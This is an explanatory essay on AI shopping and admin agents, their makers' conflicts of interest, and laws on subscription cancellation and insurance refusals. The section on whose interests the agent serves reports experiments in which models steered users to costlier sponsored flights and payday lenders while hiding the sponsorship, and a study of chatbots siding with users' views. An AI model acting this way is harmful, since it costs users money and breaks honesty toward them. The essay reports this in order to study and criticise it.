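Friction could instead move to tasks that agents can't do. Resy, a restaurant booking service, says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reported. Resy has an ordinary reason for concern, since persistent agents could take tables from everyone else, but a subscription company could make the same threat to customers who use an agent to cancel. In Huang and Xiao's markets, sellers could have relied more on the refuelling charge, which assistants couldn't avoid, but both fees fell. That counts against the idea that friction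 will move, though the sellers' customers read the terms and could have gone elsewhere.

Or friction could remain but fall only on people without agents, like the customer who pays $86. Huang and Xiao cite a simulation of airline pricing by Khaled and Ahmed Abdelghany. As booking bots spread in the simulation, only people who still booked for themselves paid the fees that airlines revealed late. This seems the most likely outcome for ordinary online subscriptions over the next year or two. Few people have agents they trust with cancellations, so a company has little reason to change pages that still work on nearly all its customers.

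To tell which forecast was right, researchers would need to know advertised prices, what people without agents pay in fees, and whether more tasks require a person to phone, sign or visit. Advertised prices alone wouldn't be enough, because they could rise whether companies dropped a fee or kept charging it to people without agents.

| If friction | Advertised prices | Fees paid by people without agents | Tasks that need a person |
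|---|---|---|---|
| Stops paying | Rise | Fall | No increase |
| Moves out of agents' reach | Change little | Shift to charges agents can't avoid | Increase |
| Falls on people without agents | Rise | Stay about the same | No increase |

Researchers could test this using the launch of Muse, which Meta released first in the US. They could compare how the same subscription company changed its prices, fees and cancellation rules there and in a country where Muse wasn't yet available. But shopping is the most common use of Muse, and any effect on cancellations may still be too small to detect. A company could provide better evidence by recording fees separately for customers with and without agents, but only if the agents identify themselves.

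## Whose interests the agent serves

An agent helps people only if it acts in their interest. Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) that Muse got Bob Lindsey $54.11 back on his shirts, but that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. Meta would earn money when Muse buys shirts, but probably nothing when it gets a partial refund.

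An agent is loyal if it makes the choices that best serve its user, whatever its maker or anyone else prefers. A conflict of interest exists when the company behind an agent would gain from a choice that is worse for the user. The conflict exists even if the agent chooses well, just as a judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict before making any ruling.

An agent can make bad recommendations without a conflict of interest. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes evidence that language models favour well-known brands. This can happen without anyone paying for it, so banning payments from sellers would not remove the bias.

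### When the company behind the agent sells advertising

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested how models behave when advertising conflicts with the user's interests. They had 23 models from seven families act as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned commission from some airlines. The company's instructions encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. In the main test, the model recommended one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers varied the sponsors at random, so a bias towards one airline could not explain the results.

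Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. The researchers counted how often the model suggested a sponsor instead, and how many of those suggestions did not disclose the sponsorship. They also had a user in financial trouble ask for advice while the model's instructions encouraged it to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans.

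| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when suggesting a sponsor | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

No model in the table did well on every test. Claude almost never promoted the lenders, but it almost never disclosed that an airline was a sponsor. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times in any model's answers, so a user who checked the facts would not have noticed anything wrong.

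The user can lose much more than the company gains. If the sponsored ticket costs $1,350 and the other $600, the company earns $135 from a 10% commission and the customer pays an extra $750. Varying the commission between 1% and 20% had no consistent effect on the models, which suggests they were following the instruction to promote sponsors rather than working out what would earn the most. They also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64%) than to users who seemed poor (49%).

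These results show how models responded to one kind of instruction, but not whether any real company gives it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests made many of them more loyal to the customer. But even then, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight over 90% of the time, so a well-meaning company would still have to test its agent.

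Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on 12 models, ten of them downloadable, and got broadly similar results. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten downloadable models, and from 53% to zero across two older OpenAI models. The table works because it puts the two prices side by side. It would help less if someone asked whether an appeal is worth making, and not at all if an agent booked a flight without showing the user the options.

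### What Meta and OpenAI promise

Muse launched without advertising, and Meta (2026) promises that it does not share people's conversations, or the data on their cloud machines, with its ad systems. By contrast, Roytburg (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use conversations with its older chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the ads and recommendations in people's feeds. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* points out that the promise about Muse is a policy, which Meta could withdraw. Meta has also announced a version that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. That would make the promise much harder to break, because Meta could not read the conversations.

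Neither promise rules out commissions. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. People who shop with Muse spend an average of over $200 per purchase, according to Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

If every shop paid Meta the same percentage fee, Meta would have no reason to prefer one shop to another, though it would still earn more from expensive purchases. If one shop paid 5% and another 1%, Meta would earn $10 from the first and $2 from the second on the same $200 coat. In both cases, Meta would have more reason to improve Muse's shopping than its ability to cancel subscriptions or chase refunds, so Muse could become a poor tool against friction even if all its recommendations were honest.

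OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Maier and colleagues cite reports that within six weeks these were bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year. OpenAI said it would label the ads, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence the answers. If it keeps to this, its ads differ from those in the flight experiment, where the model itself promoted the sponsor. Dots' users pay at least $20 a month, so OpenAI has less need for sellers' money there, but a company can charge both users and sellers.

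### Agents that earn from savings, sales or both sides

Taking a share of what an agent saves gives its maker a reason to save the user money, but their interests can still conflict. Suppose the maker gets 20% of any refund, and a shop offers a user $300 of the $500 it owes her. Another round of emails and calls would cost the maker $25 and have an even chance of getting the other $200. On average, that round would be worth $80 to the user after the maker's share, but only $20 to the maker, so the maker does better if she accepts the $300. The maker also earns its share from false savings, such as cancelling a subscription that the user still needs.

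A flat monthly fee avoids both problems, but it gives the agent's maker a reason to keep charging users who have forgotten about the agent. If an agent that looks for forgotten subscriptions reported its own, its maker would lose a customer.

A shop's own assistant has the most obvious conflict of interest. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) reports that Walmart's chief executive told investors in April that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. That is weak evidence that Sparky makes people spend more, since people planning a big shop may be more likely to use it. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher warn that a biased algorithm may be much harder to detect than a biased salesperson. A customer who asks a shop's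 assistant whether she can return a coat is asking the company that would have to refund her. The answer may well be right, but she should check it against the written policy.

One model company may also supply both an insurer and a patient contesting the insurer's refusal. Owens and Law note that a real estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller, because one wants a low price and the other a high one. The comparison only partly fits, because the model company rents the same software to both sides, much as a phone company carries both sides' calls, and argues for neither. It would fit better if the company let the patient's conversations reach the insurer, or adjusted its models to please the insurer because the insurer was the bigger customer.

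A company that supplied both sides would also gain from the dispute itself. In the contest model of insurance appeals, each side spends $250 on letters about a $1,000 treatment, so the company would receive $500 if all that spending went to it. It would receive only $180 when the medical records clearly favour the patient. The company therefore has little financial reason to help both sides agree on the facts, although competitors might offer to.

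### Agreeing with the user too much

People also want agents to take their side, and this can work against their interests. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed decisions with a chatbot, across 30 types of problem that social scientists often study. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it.

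Claude's advice to the woman who regretted buying a $25,000 ring may have gone wrong in this way. Serving a person's interests often requires disagreeing with her, and a loyal adviser would have told this woman to ask the jeweller for a refund first, even if she was angry and wanted to hear something else.

Sometimes a lie would help the user, as when a customer has dropped her phone in the bath and the warranty form asks about water damage. If her agent's only goal were to get her money, it would answer no. She might hesitate to lie on the form herself, but *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites research showing that delegating to a machine can make people feel less responsible and behave less honestly.

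Lawyers must argue their client's case, but they may not knowingly use false evidence or bring a claim with no basis. An agent could follow a similar rule, making the strongest honest case for its user but refusing, for example, to submit a warranty form with a false answer.

The limits protect people other than the shop. If agents routinely demanded $200 for $100 worth of damage, a shop might learn to pay half of whatever a letter asks for. Those agents' users would then get the $100 they were owed, while an honest customer who asked for $100 would get $50. Agents also owe some care to people outside the dispute, such as the seller whose home address Muse gave to a buyer.

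Endless filing is harder to rule out, because each filing may be honest. An agent with a duty only to its user would have to keep appealing as long as she might gain, whatever the burden on reviewers and other patients. A reasonable limit would let the agent appeal once with everything relevant, and again only if it had new evidence. Reviewers could enforce this more easily than a ban on weak cases, since they can see whether a second appeal contains anything new.

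### Binding agents by a duty of loyalty

Brokers and lawyers have long had legal duties of loyalty to their clients, and several proposals would extend similar duties to AI agents. *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents*, from the US non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, suggests that an agent's provider could accept a duty to run it in the user's best interests. Consumer Reports would put the duty into the terms of service and support it with encryption, privacy standards and a way to trace each action to the user who authorised it. It is working on the idea with Stanford University in a project called Loyal Agents. It is also exploring whether to build agents itself, so it could benefit if the public came to expect this standard.

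Owens and Law of the Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive US policy group, want the law to impose the duty on companies whether or not they accept it. In their example, an agent booking a holiday flight would have to find the cheapest one that meets the user's criteria, not the one that earns the agent's maker the biggest kickback.

Others would start by requiring companies to disclose their conflicts of interest, as the European Law Institute's model rules for digital assistants would. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) describes these rules and suggests combining disclosure with "loyalty by design", which would require providers to build agents that serve the user.

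Disclosure alone would probably do little. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites a finding that many readers fail to recognise a sponsored recommendation even when it carries a disclosure. A user has even less chance to notice if an agent buys something while she is asleep. A duty of loyalty goes further because it governs the choice itself. It could still allow Meta's fee, since brokers can often earn commission if the client knows and agrees. But if a shop that paid Meta $2 was better for the user than one that paid $10, Muse would have to choose the first.

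*Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy* (Pasquale and Carter, 2025) lists two further options. Governments could license consumer agents only if their makers prove that the agents have protections against bias, or could build agents themselves, as the US government once built free software for filing taxes. A public agent would not have to serve advertisers. But the government saves money when people don't claim benefits, so an agent that helped with claims would need some independence from the agency that pays the benefits.

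### Objections to the duty

Critics can fairly call "best interests" vague. The cheapest flight that meets a user's criteria may land at two in the morning, which she never thought to rule out. But brokers work under similarly vague duties, and some breaches are easy to recognise, such as sending a customer to a similar flight at twice the price because the airline pays for the referral. Owens and Law argue that a company that says its systems are too complex for such a duty is giving a reason not to release its agents. That is fair if the company can't stop its agent from favouring sponsors, but too demanding if every poor choice counts as disloyal, since honest human brokers also make mistakes.

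Users can seldom see when an agent puts its maker's interests ahead of theirs. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) explains that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer someone towards the actions that earn the company money. The agent might compare flights fairly but search only the booking site that pays its maker, and someone who books two flights a year could never tell.

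An auditor could test whether commissions affect the choices of real agents by repeating the flight experiment on them. The auditor would give an agent the same task several hundred times, with the commission switched on for half of the runs, and compare the choices. This would require the maker's cooperation, or a legal power to demand it, because only the maker can switch the commissions off. Bartholomew and Becher propose standard labels, checked by outside auditors, that state which sources an agent consults and whether it favours particular sellers.

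To be loyal, an agent must also know what its user wants, and the user may not know. A man who has paid for an unused gym membership for a year might want his agent to cancel it or to nag him into going. An agent that learns only from his past behaviour may hold him to his old habits, which Bartholomew and Becher call "freezing the self". They want every shopping agent to have an off switch for purchases with personal meaning, such as gifts. An agent can also ask users what they want, as long as it doesn't ask too often.

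Pasquale and Carter worry about what happens to public rules if people rely on private agents. They discuss agents that would read companies' privacy terms and reject bad ones. They fear that companies that depend on personal data will jointly promote their own agents, which will gradually start accepting the bad terms again. If these agents displaced the honest ones, businesses would in effect be setting privacy policy.

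Pasquale and Carter raise another problem that even a perfectly loyal agent would not solve. A customer might sensibly let her bank track what she does in other apps in return for a small discount. Once millions of customers have done the same, the bank has information worth far more than all the discounts. Each agent served its user well, but the users as a group got a bad deal. They think strong government regulation may be the best solution, but support agents as the second best because they don't expect such regulation from the US federal government.

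Similarly, a legislator who hears complaints about a six-click cancellation process could reply that anyone can get a free agent to do the clicking. People without agents would still have to click through it, and people with agents would depend on the companies that built them. A duty of loyalty would help only people with agents, so it can't replace rules that limit how hard companies can make it to cancel.

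### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

US law had rules for contracts made by software long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 52 states and territories have adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. Under UETA, two such agents can make a binding contract even if no human knew what they had agreed to. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract is likewise not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

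These rules work against the man whose agent got him a $30,000 place at an exclusive gathering. He couldn't avoid the fee just by saying he never saw the terms, and would have to argue that the agent's action wasn't legally his. According to Consumer Reports, UETA would let him reverse the deal if he and the organiser had agreed on a safeguard, such as a spending limit, and the organiser had ignored it. But a limit he had set only in his agent's settings would probably not count, because the organiser never agreed to it.

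He might try to recover the money from the company that made the agent. Pasquale and Carter note that the two laws don't address this, and that the law on claims against AI developers is still taking shape. Consumer Reports thinks much depends on how the agent identifies itself. If it signs in with the user's own password, it may be unclear whether the user, the provider or the seller is responsible for a mistake. If the provider acts under its own name, with user permission that the seller can check, then it is legally the user's agent and may owe the user a duty to act competently. Dots can sign in with saved passwords, which puts them closer to the first case.

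Companies find it harder to avoid responsibility for their own agents. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had made up, as Wu and colleagues mention. Under non-binding guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, businesses are responsible for their AI agents in the same way as for their human agents, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

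Making each side answer for its own agent would be harder on the user than on the shop. A shop can test its agent on thousands of conversations and spread the cost of mistakes over all its sales. The user can't inspect the agent she rents, and a single mistake may cost her a month's pay. The agent's maker can prevent mistakes and insure against them more easily than she can, which is a good reason to make the maker pay for at least the mistakes its testing should have caught.

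Busch finds that EU consumer law gives little guidance on how the user, the agent's provider and the seller should share the loss when an agent buys the wrong product, overspends because of a fault or obeys hidden instructions on a web page. Some of these cases may instead fall under the rules on product safety or unauthorised payments. It is also unclear whether an agent can place a valid order alone. Online sellers must get the consumer to acknowledge explicitly that she will have to pay, usually by clicking a button, and nobody has settled whether her agent's click counts.

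Busch suggests lighter rules where a person confirms each purchase and stricter ones where the agent acts alone, including a requirement that a person confirm anything above a certain amount. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though he would put new duties on companies like them. A confirmation rule would probably have stopped the $30,000 booking. It would not help someone whose agent cancels a $10 backup service and loses her photos, because a mistake can do far more harm than the amount of money involved suggests.

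## Laws that limit friction

To help people who have no AI agent, lawmakers have to limit the friction itself. They can require companies to make leaving as easy as joining. They can also require organisations to involve a person, answer quickly with reasons, or prove their case, and can penalise them for wrong answers.

Suppose a woman signs up online for a language course that costs $40 a month. In March she asks to cancel. The company accepts cancellations only through a chatbot, which offers her two discounts and ends the chat without confirming the cancellation. She assumes she has cancelled. By July she has paid another $160. When she asks for it back, software rejects the request within a second because the company has no record of a cancellation.

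| Kind of rule | What it would change for her |
|---|---|
| Leaving must be as easy as joining | She could have cancelled on the website in a few clicks |
| A person must be involved | She could have asked for a member of staff in March, or someone would have had to read her refund request in July |
| The company must answer quickly and give reasons | She would have expected a written confirmation in March and noticed that none came |
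| The company must prove its case | It would have to show that she chose to stay, or refund her |
| Wrongful charges bring a penalty | Keeping the $160 could cost the company more than $160 |

Software can satisfy some of these rules on paper and leave her no better off.

### Leaving as easily as joining

In the US, the FTC adopted a national click-to-cancel rule in 2024 by a vote of three to two. It let customers who had signed up on a website cancel on a website too. According to Haynes Boone's *Click to Cancel Rule for Subscription Providers*, a company could not make customers cancel through a chatbot unless they had signed up through one.

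A federal appeals court struck down the rule in July 2025, six days before it was due to take effect (Covington, *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule*, 2025). The court did so because the FTC had not published a preliminary analysis, which it must do when amending a rule in a way that will affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The FTC had expected a smaller effect. A judge who presided over the FTC's hearing had called that estimate "clearly unrealistically low", but the agency went ahead without the analysis (Mayer Brown, 2025). The threshold is low for a rule covering so many businesses, since $100 million is 0.4% of what Amazon alone collects in Prime fees each year. The court did not decide whether requiring easy cancellation was a good idea.

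In February 2026 the FTC formally restored its 1973 rule, which covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In such a plan, a book club might send a title every month unless the member declines it in time. On 11 March the FTC asked for comments on a new rule by 13 April (Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur*, 2026). BCLP expects the process to take years (*I'm Not Dead Yet*). Until then the FTC can sue under an older law on online sales, as it did with Amazon and Uber, but in each case it has to argue that cancelling was not "simple".

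About 30 states have their own click-to-cancel rules, according to Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). New York City's took effect on 1 October 2026. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026), cancelling must be as easy as signing up and possible through the same medium. People who joined in person, at a gym for example, must also be able to cancel online. A company may still offer a discount to customers who are leaving, but it may not use the offer to obstruct or unreasonably delay them, and it may not hang up on people who call to cancel. Banks, alarm companies and several other kinds of business are exempt.

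The UK's new rules on cancelling subscriptions are due to start on 1 January 2027. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* requires companies to let people cancel without any step that is "not reasonably necessary", and to let them cancel online if they joined online. The government had planned to start in spring 2027 but brought the date forward in *PM starts roll out of 'everyday fixes' on the cost of living* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The detailed *Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* were still a draft awaiting Parliament's approval in early December. They apply only to new contracts, so people who subscribe before 1 January get none of these rights. Draft guidance quoted in Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* also excludes utilities, insurance and telecoms.

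Since 19 June 2026, EU Directive 2023/2673 has required a button for withdrawing from contracts made online, but only during the cooling-off period, which usually lasts 14 days. The European Commission scheduled its proposal for a wider Digital Fairness Act for the end of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on it. Germany already goes further than the directive. Since July 2022, its Civil Code has required a cancel button for most subscriptions that people can take out online, and customers of a company without one can leave at any time without notice.

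AI makes it harder to compare joining with leaving. If the language course signs people up through a chatbot, it can have them cancel through the same chatbot, which might enrol them in one minute and then spend twenty trying to talk them out of leaving. New York's rule would forbid this because it requires cancelling to be as easy as joining, as well as available through the same medium. But an inspector can't count clicks when every conversation is different. The city could instead use software to pose as a few hundred customers, join and then cancel, and compare how long each step took.

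The most useful provision for people with agents may be one in the UK Act that lets a customer end a subscription with any "clear statement" of her decision. Her agent could email that statement even if the company blocked agents from its website or hid the cancel button. The provision predates agents and doesn't mention them, and a company might doubt that the email came from its customer. It could ask her to confirm with one tap, which would take her less time than using a cancellation page.

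### What companies object to

British companies objected most to the new refund rules. Someone whose trial or yearly contract renews automatically has 14 days to cancel and pays only for the days that have passed. If a gym membership renews at £365 a year, a member could go every day for ten days, cancel and pay £10. Streaming companies feared that people would "binge and cancel", and wanted customers who had used the service to lose the refund.

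In its *Government response to consultation on the implementation of the new subscription contracts* (2026), the UK government kept the rule for renewals because it was not persuaded that the risk was substantial. It will still let sellers of digital content ask new customers to give up the refund during their first 14 days. The government's view of the risk is reasonable given how people behave now, since cancelling on the right day takes some planning. An agent could do it every time. If many people told their agents to, the risk to companies would become much more serious, and the government could respond by basing refunds on use.

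The government estimates that people in the UK spend £1.6 billion a year on 9.7 million subscriptions they don't want, and that the new regime will benefit consumers by £400 million a year, about a quarter of that amount. Making cancellation easy doesn't help people who have forgotten they are paying, so the UK and New York rules also require reminders.

Companies also warn about accidental cancellation. During the FTC's rulemaking, the US cable industry's trade association argued that customers might easily misunderstand what they would lose by cancelling. Some would, and an agent acting on a guess could make the same mistake. But someone who cancels a video service by accident finds out the next time she tries to watch something, while someone who renews by accident may not notice for a year. Accidental cancellation is harder to notice with services that people rely on without actively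 using, such as file backups. A rule could require those companies to keep a customer's data for a month and let her undo the cancellation, which would protect her better than showing her extra pages when she cancels.

Industry groups told New York City that state law was already enough and that a local rule would cause confusion. The city replied that its rule follows state law except on penalties, refunds and the ways people can cancel. Complying with 30 state laws and a city rule adds to companies' costs, but a national company can limit them by offering everyone the cancellation process that the strictest of these rules requires.

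### A person who decides

For health insurance, lawmakers have mostly tried to keep a human in the decision. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes the rules in force in May:

- Medicare Advantage plans may not judge medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances, and a health professional must review refusals on that ground.
- In Medicaid, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make any refusal by a managed care plan, though the rule doesn't mention AI.
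- Employers' plans must give every claim a "full and fair" review. No federal guidance explains what that means when software does the reviewing.
- Some states allow only a licensed professional to refuse care. In Illinois this must be a "clinical peer", and an automated process can't be the sole basis for the refusal.

By April 2026 nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Some require more than human involvement. Utah makes insurers disclose that they use AI, and Texas lets its regulator inspect the software at any time.

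A signature is a weak form of human review. Doctors signed off on Cigna's PxDx refusals after an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to ProPublica. Arizona's law has stricter wording because it requires a health care provider to review the request "independently" before a refusal, the Kansas Legislative Research Department reports in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Neither "peer" nor "independently" specifies how long a review must take.

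A minimum review time would discourage insurers from refusing small claims but do little about larger ones. Ten minutes of a doctor's time at $200 an hour costs about $33, which would make it pointless to refuse a $30 claim but would hardly affect a $500 one, because so few people appeal. A human reviewer is useful if she is willing to disagree with the software. Regulators could measure that by asking insurers how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation to refuse a claim. If reviewers accept 9,990 out of 10,000 such recommendations, either the software is excellent or the review is a formality. The share of appealed refusals that independent reviewers reverse would help regulators tell which.

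KFF notes that these laws mainly cover judgements of medical necessity and may not cover administrative refusals. In its data on marketplace plans, lack of medical necessity made up only 5% of insurers' reasons for refusing claims. An insurer could therefore obey a strict human-review law and still let software make most of its refusals.

A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts self-insured health plans from most state insurance rules. In these plans, the employer pays its workers' medical bills itself, usually with an insurer handling the paperwork. KFF says most workers with employer coverage are in one. States do regulate the insurance that other employers buy, so Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* overcounts when it puts all 156 million people with employer coverage beyond state law. ERISA also requires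 employers to act in their workers' interests, but workers have not yet won a case against an employer over its health plan on that ground. The US Labor Department has had more success, reaching a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients after it accused a large administrator of refusing claims in bulk without looking at each one.

Federal policy could also weaken state laws. Republicans in Congress failed to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in 2026 the administration asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. An executive order can't by itself cancel a state law of this kind, as the National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. The administration also says states should keep general powers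 to protect consumers. A law that lets only doctors deny care, whatever tools they use, may therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at AI.

### A person to talk to

Europe has gone furthest in giving people a right to reach a human and a separate right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally entitles people to human intervention when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. The directive that introduced the withdrawal button also lets people who buy financial services online ask for a human instead of a chatbot. In December 2025, Spain passed a customer service law that requires large companies to answer 95% of calls within three minutes, on average, and to put callers through to a person if they ask. Companies had a year to adapt. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would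 give callers a similar right to reach a person based in the US.

How much a right to reach a human helps customers depends on what the human is allowed to do. If the woman had reached an employee at the language course who could only repeat the two discounts, she would have been no better off. A chatbot with the power to cancel would have solved her problem in March. A better rule would entitle customers to reach a person or system that can grant their request, and reserve the right to a human for cases where the software makes a mistake.

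Companies could fairly object if customers' agents also used the right to speak to a person. A ten-minute call with an employee paid $20 an hour costs the company over $3, but almost nothing for the customer whose agent is calling. A law could let the company answer an agent with software, as long as the customer can join the call and ask for a person.

### Quick answers and reasons

Software can meet almost any deadline, so an insurer could comply with the federal deadlines for answering prior authorization requests, which took effect in January 2026, by refusing every request immediately. Deadlines help most when the problem is delay, as it was for Medicare patients in the WISeR pilot who waited weeks for a letter, and do little for someone who was refused instantly.

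Written confirmation is more useful because a customer who expects it can tell from its absence that the cancellation may have failed. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* requires companies to send a notice acknowledging each cancellation. If the woman had known to expect one, she might have gone back in March. Her agent would know, and could ask again the same day.

A language model can also write a fluent reason for any refusal, so a duty to give reasons achieves little if nobody checks them. A customer's agent can check reasons quickly if they are specific. If a company says it has no cancellation on record, an agent that saved the chat could disprove this in minutes, but it could not check a statement like "Your request does not meet our criteria." A good rule would therefore require the company to name the clause or record it relied on. It would also stop the company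 from switching to a new reason on appeal, since otherwise its software could keep producing new ones.

### Making the organisation prove its case

In most disputes over friction, the organisation keeps the money if the customer doesn't reply or can't find a letter she needs. Some rules shift this risk to the organisation. New York City has proposed a fee rule that would require companies to keep records showing the basis for each fee. If a company couldn't produce them, the city's allegations would count as true unless the company disproved them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

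The UK is also making refunds easier to claim. The government's original plan would have made customers prove that a company's breach had cost them money. Consumer groups and regulators said that customers would probably get nothing, because the company usually has the stronger position. The government agreed to list specific breaches for which customers can claim a refund without proving any loss.

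This type of rule works best when both sides use software, because a machine-written refusal no longer settles the dispute. If the language course's provider had to show that the woman chose to stay, it would have to produce the March chat, in which she asked to cancel. If it had deleted the chat, it would have to pay.

The obvious weakness is false claims. Someone who forgot to cancel could have an agent write that she tried in March, and the company would lose if it had no record to contradict her. Honest companies could protect themselves by keeping chats and call recordings for a year, which is cheap compared with employing someone to argue about each claim. The UK's plan also includes safeguards against unfair claims. The balance is harder to strike for government benefits, because an agency that had to disprove every claim would pay more people who aren't entitled to them. But the law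 could at least require an agency to prove that someone owes it money, which would have stopped most of the debts under Robodebt.

### Penalties

New York City's penalties are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The company must also refund whatever it charged after the customer's first attempt to cancel, so the woman would get her $160 back.

Suppose the city counts each customer as a separate violation, and the company keeps $160 from each of 10,000 people who tried to leave. At $3,500 a violation, obstruction stops being profitable once the city proves its case for about 4.4% of these customers, or roughly 440 people. In 2025 the city received just over 100 complaints about difficult cancellations across all companies. The penalty is too small to make obstruction unprofitable if hardly anyone complains. Stateline similarly reports that health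 insurers can easily absorb state fines.

Agents could change that, because a user could complain to the city with one instruction and attach the chat as proof of the date of the first attempt. The city would then need enough staff, or software of its own, to handle thousands of complaints. The UK's approach depends less on counting victims. Katrina Anderson, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, writes that the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher, without going to court. A handful of well-documented cases could be enough for such a fine.

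### Governments' own paperwork

Governments have written fewer rules to limit the friction they create themselves. The main US law is the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must estimate how long answering will take, invite comments and get approval from the White House budget office. The government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks a valid approval number.

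The Paperwork Reduction Act has done more to measure paperwork than to reduce it. Americans spent an estimated 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, 35 years after Congress passed the Act. These estimates leave out people who gave up on a form, though they may be the ones it harmed most.

Sunstein has proposed that organisations carry out sludge audits, in which staff work through a process as a claimant would, record every step, wait and required document, and then ask which of them serve a purpose. The government of New South Wales, in Australia, trains its agencies to do this. An audit helps claimants only if the agency then changes something, so the best test is what happens after the change. In Los Angeles, approvals rose after the agency let food stamp applicants choose when to phone for their interviews. Counting steps would not have revealed the problem in San Francisco,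 where everyone had the same interview and only its date mattered. Agencies also need to compare outcomes to find problems like that.

AI agents could make official estimates of how long forms take misleading. Suppose a form takes everyone an hour, and then half the applicants get agents that cut their time to five minutes. The average falls to 32.5 minutes. The agency then adds 50 minutes of questions, which the agents answer from their users' files without taking any more of the users' time. The average rises to 57.5 minutes, still below the original hour, but applicants without agents now spend 110 minutes on the form. The budget office could prevent this by requiring agencies to report the time for people without agents separately, along with how many people start the form and never finish it.
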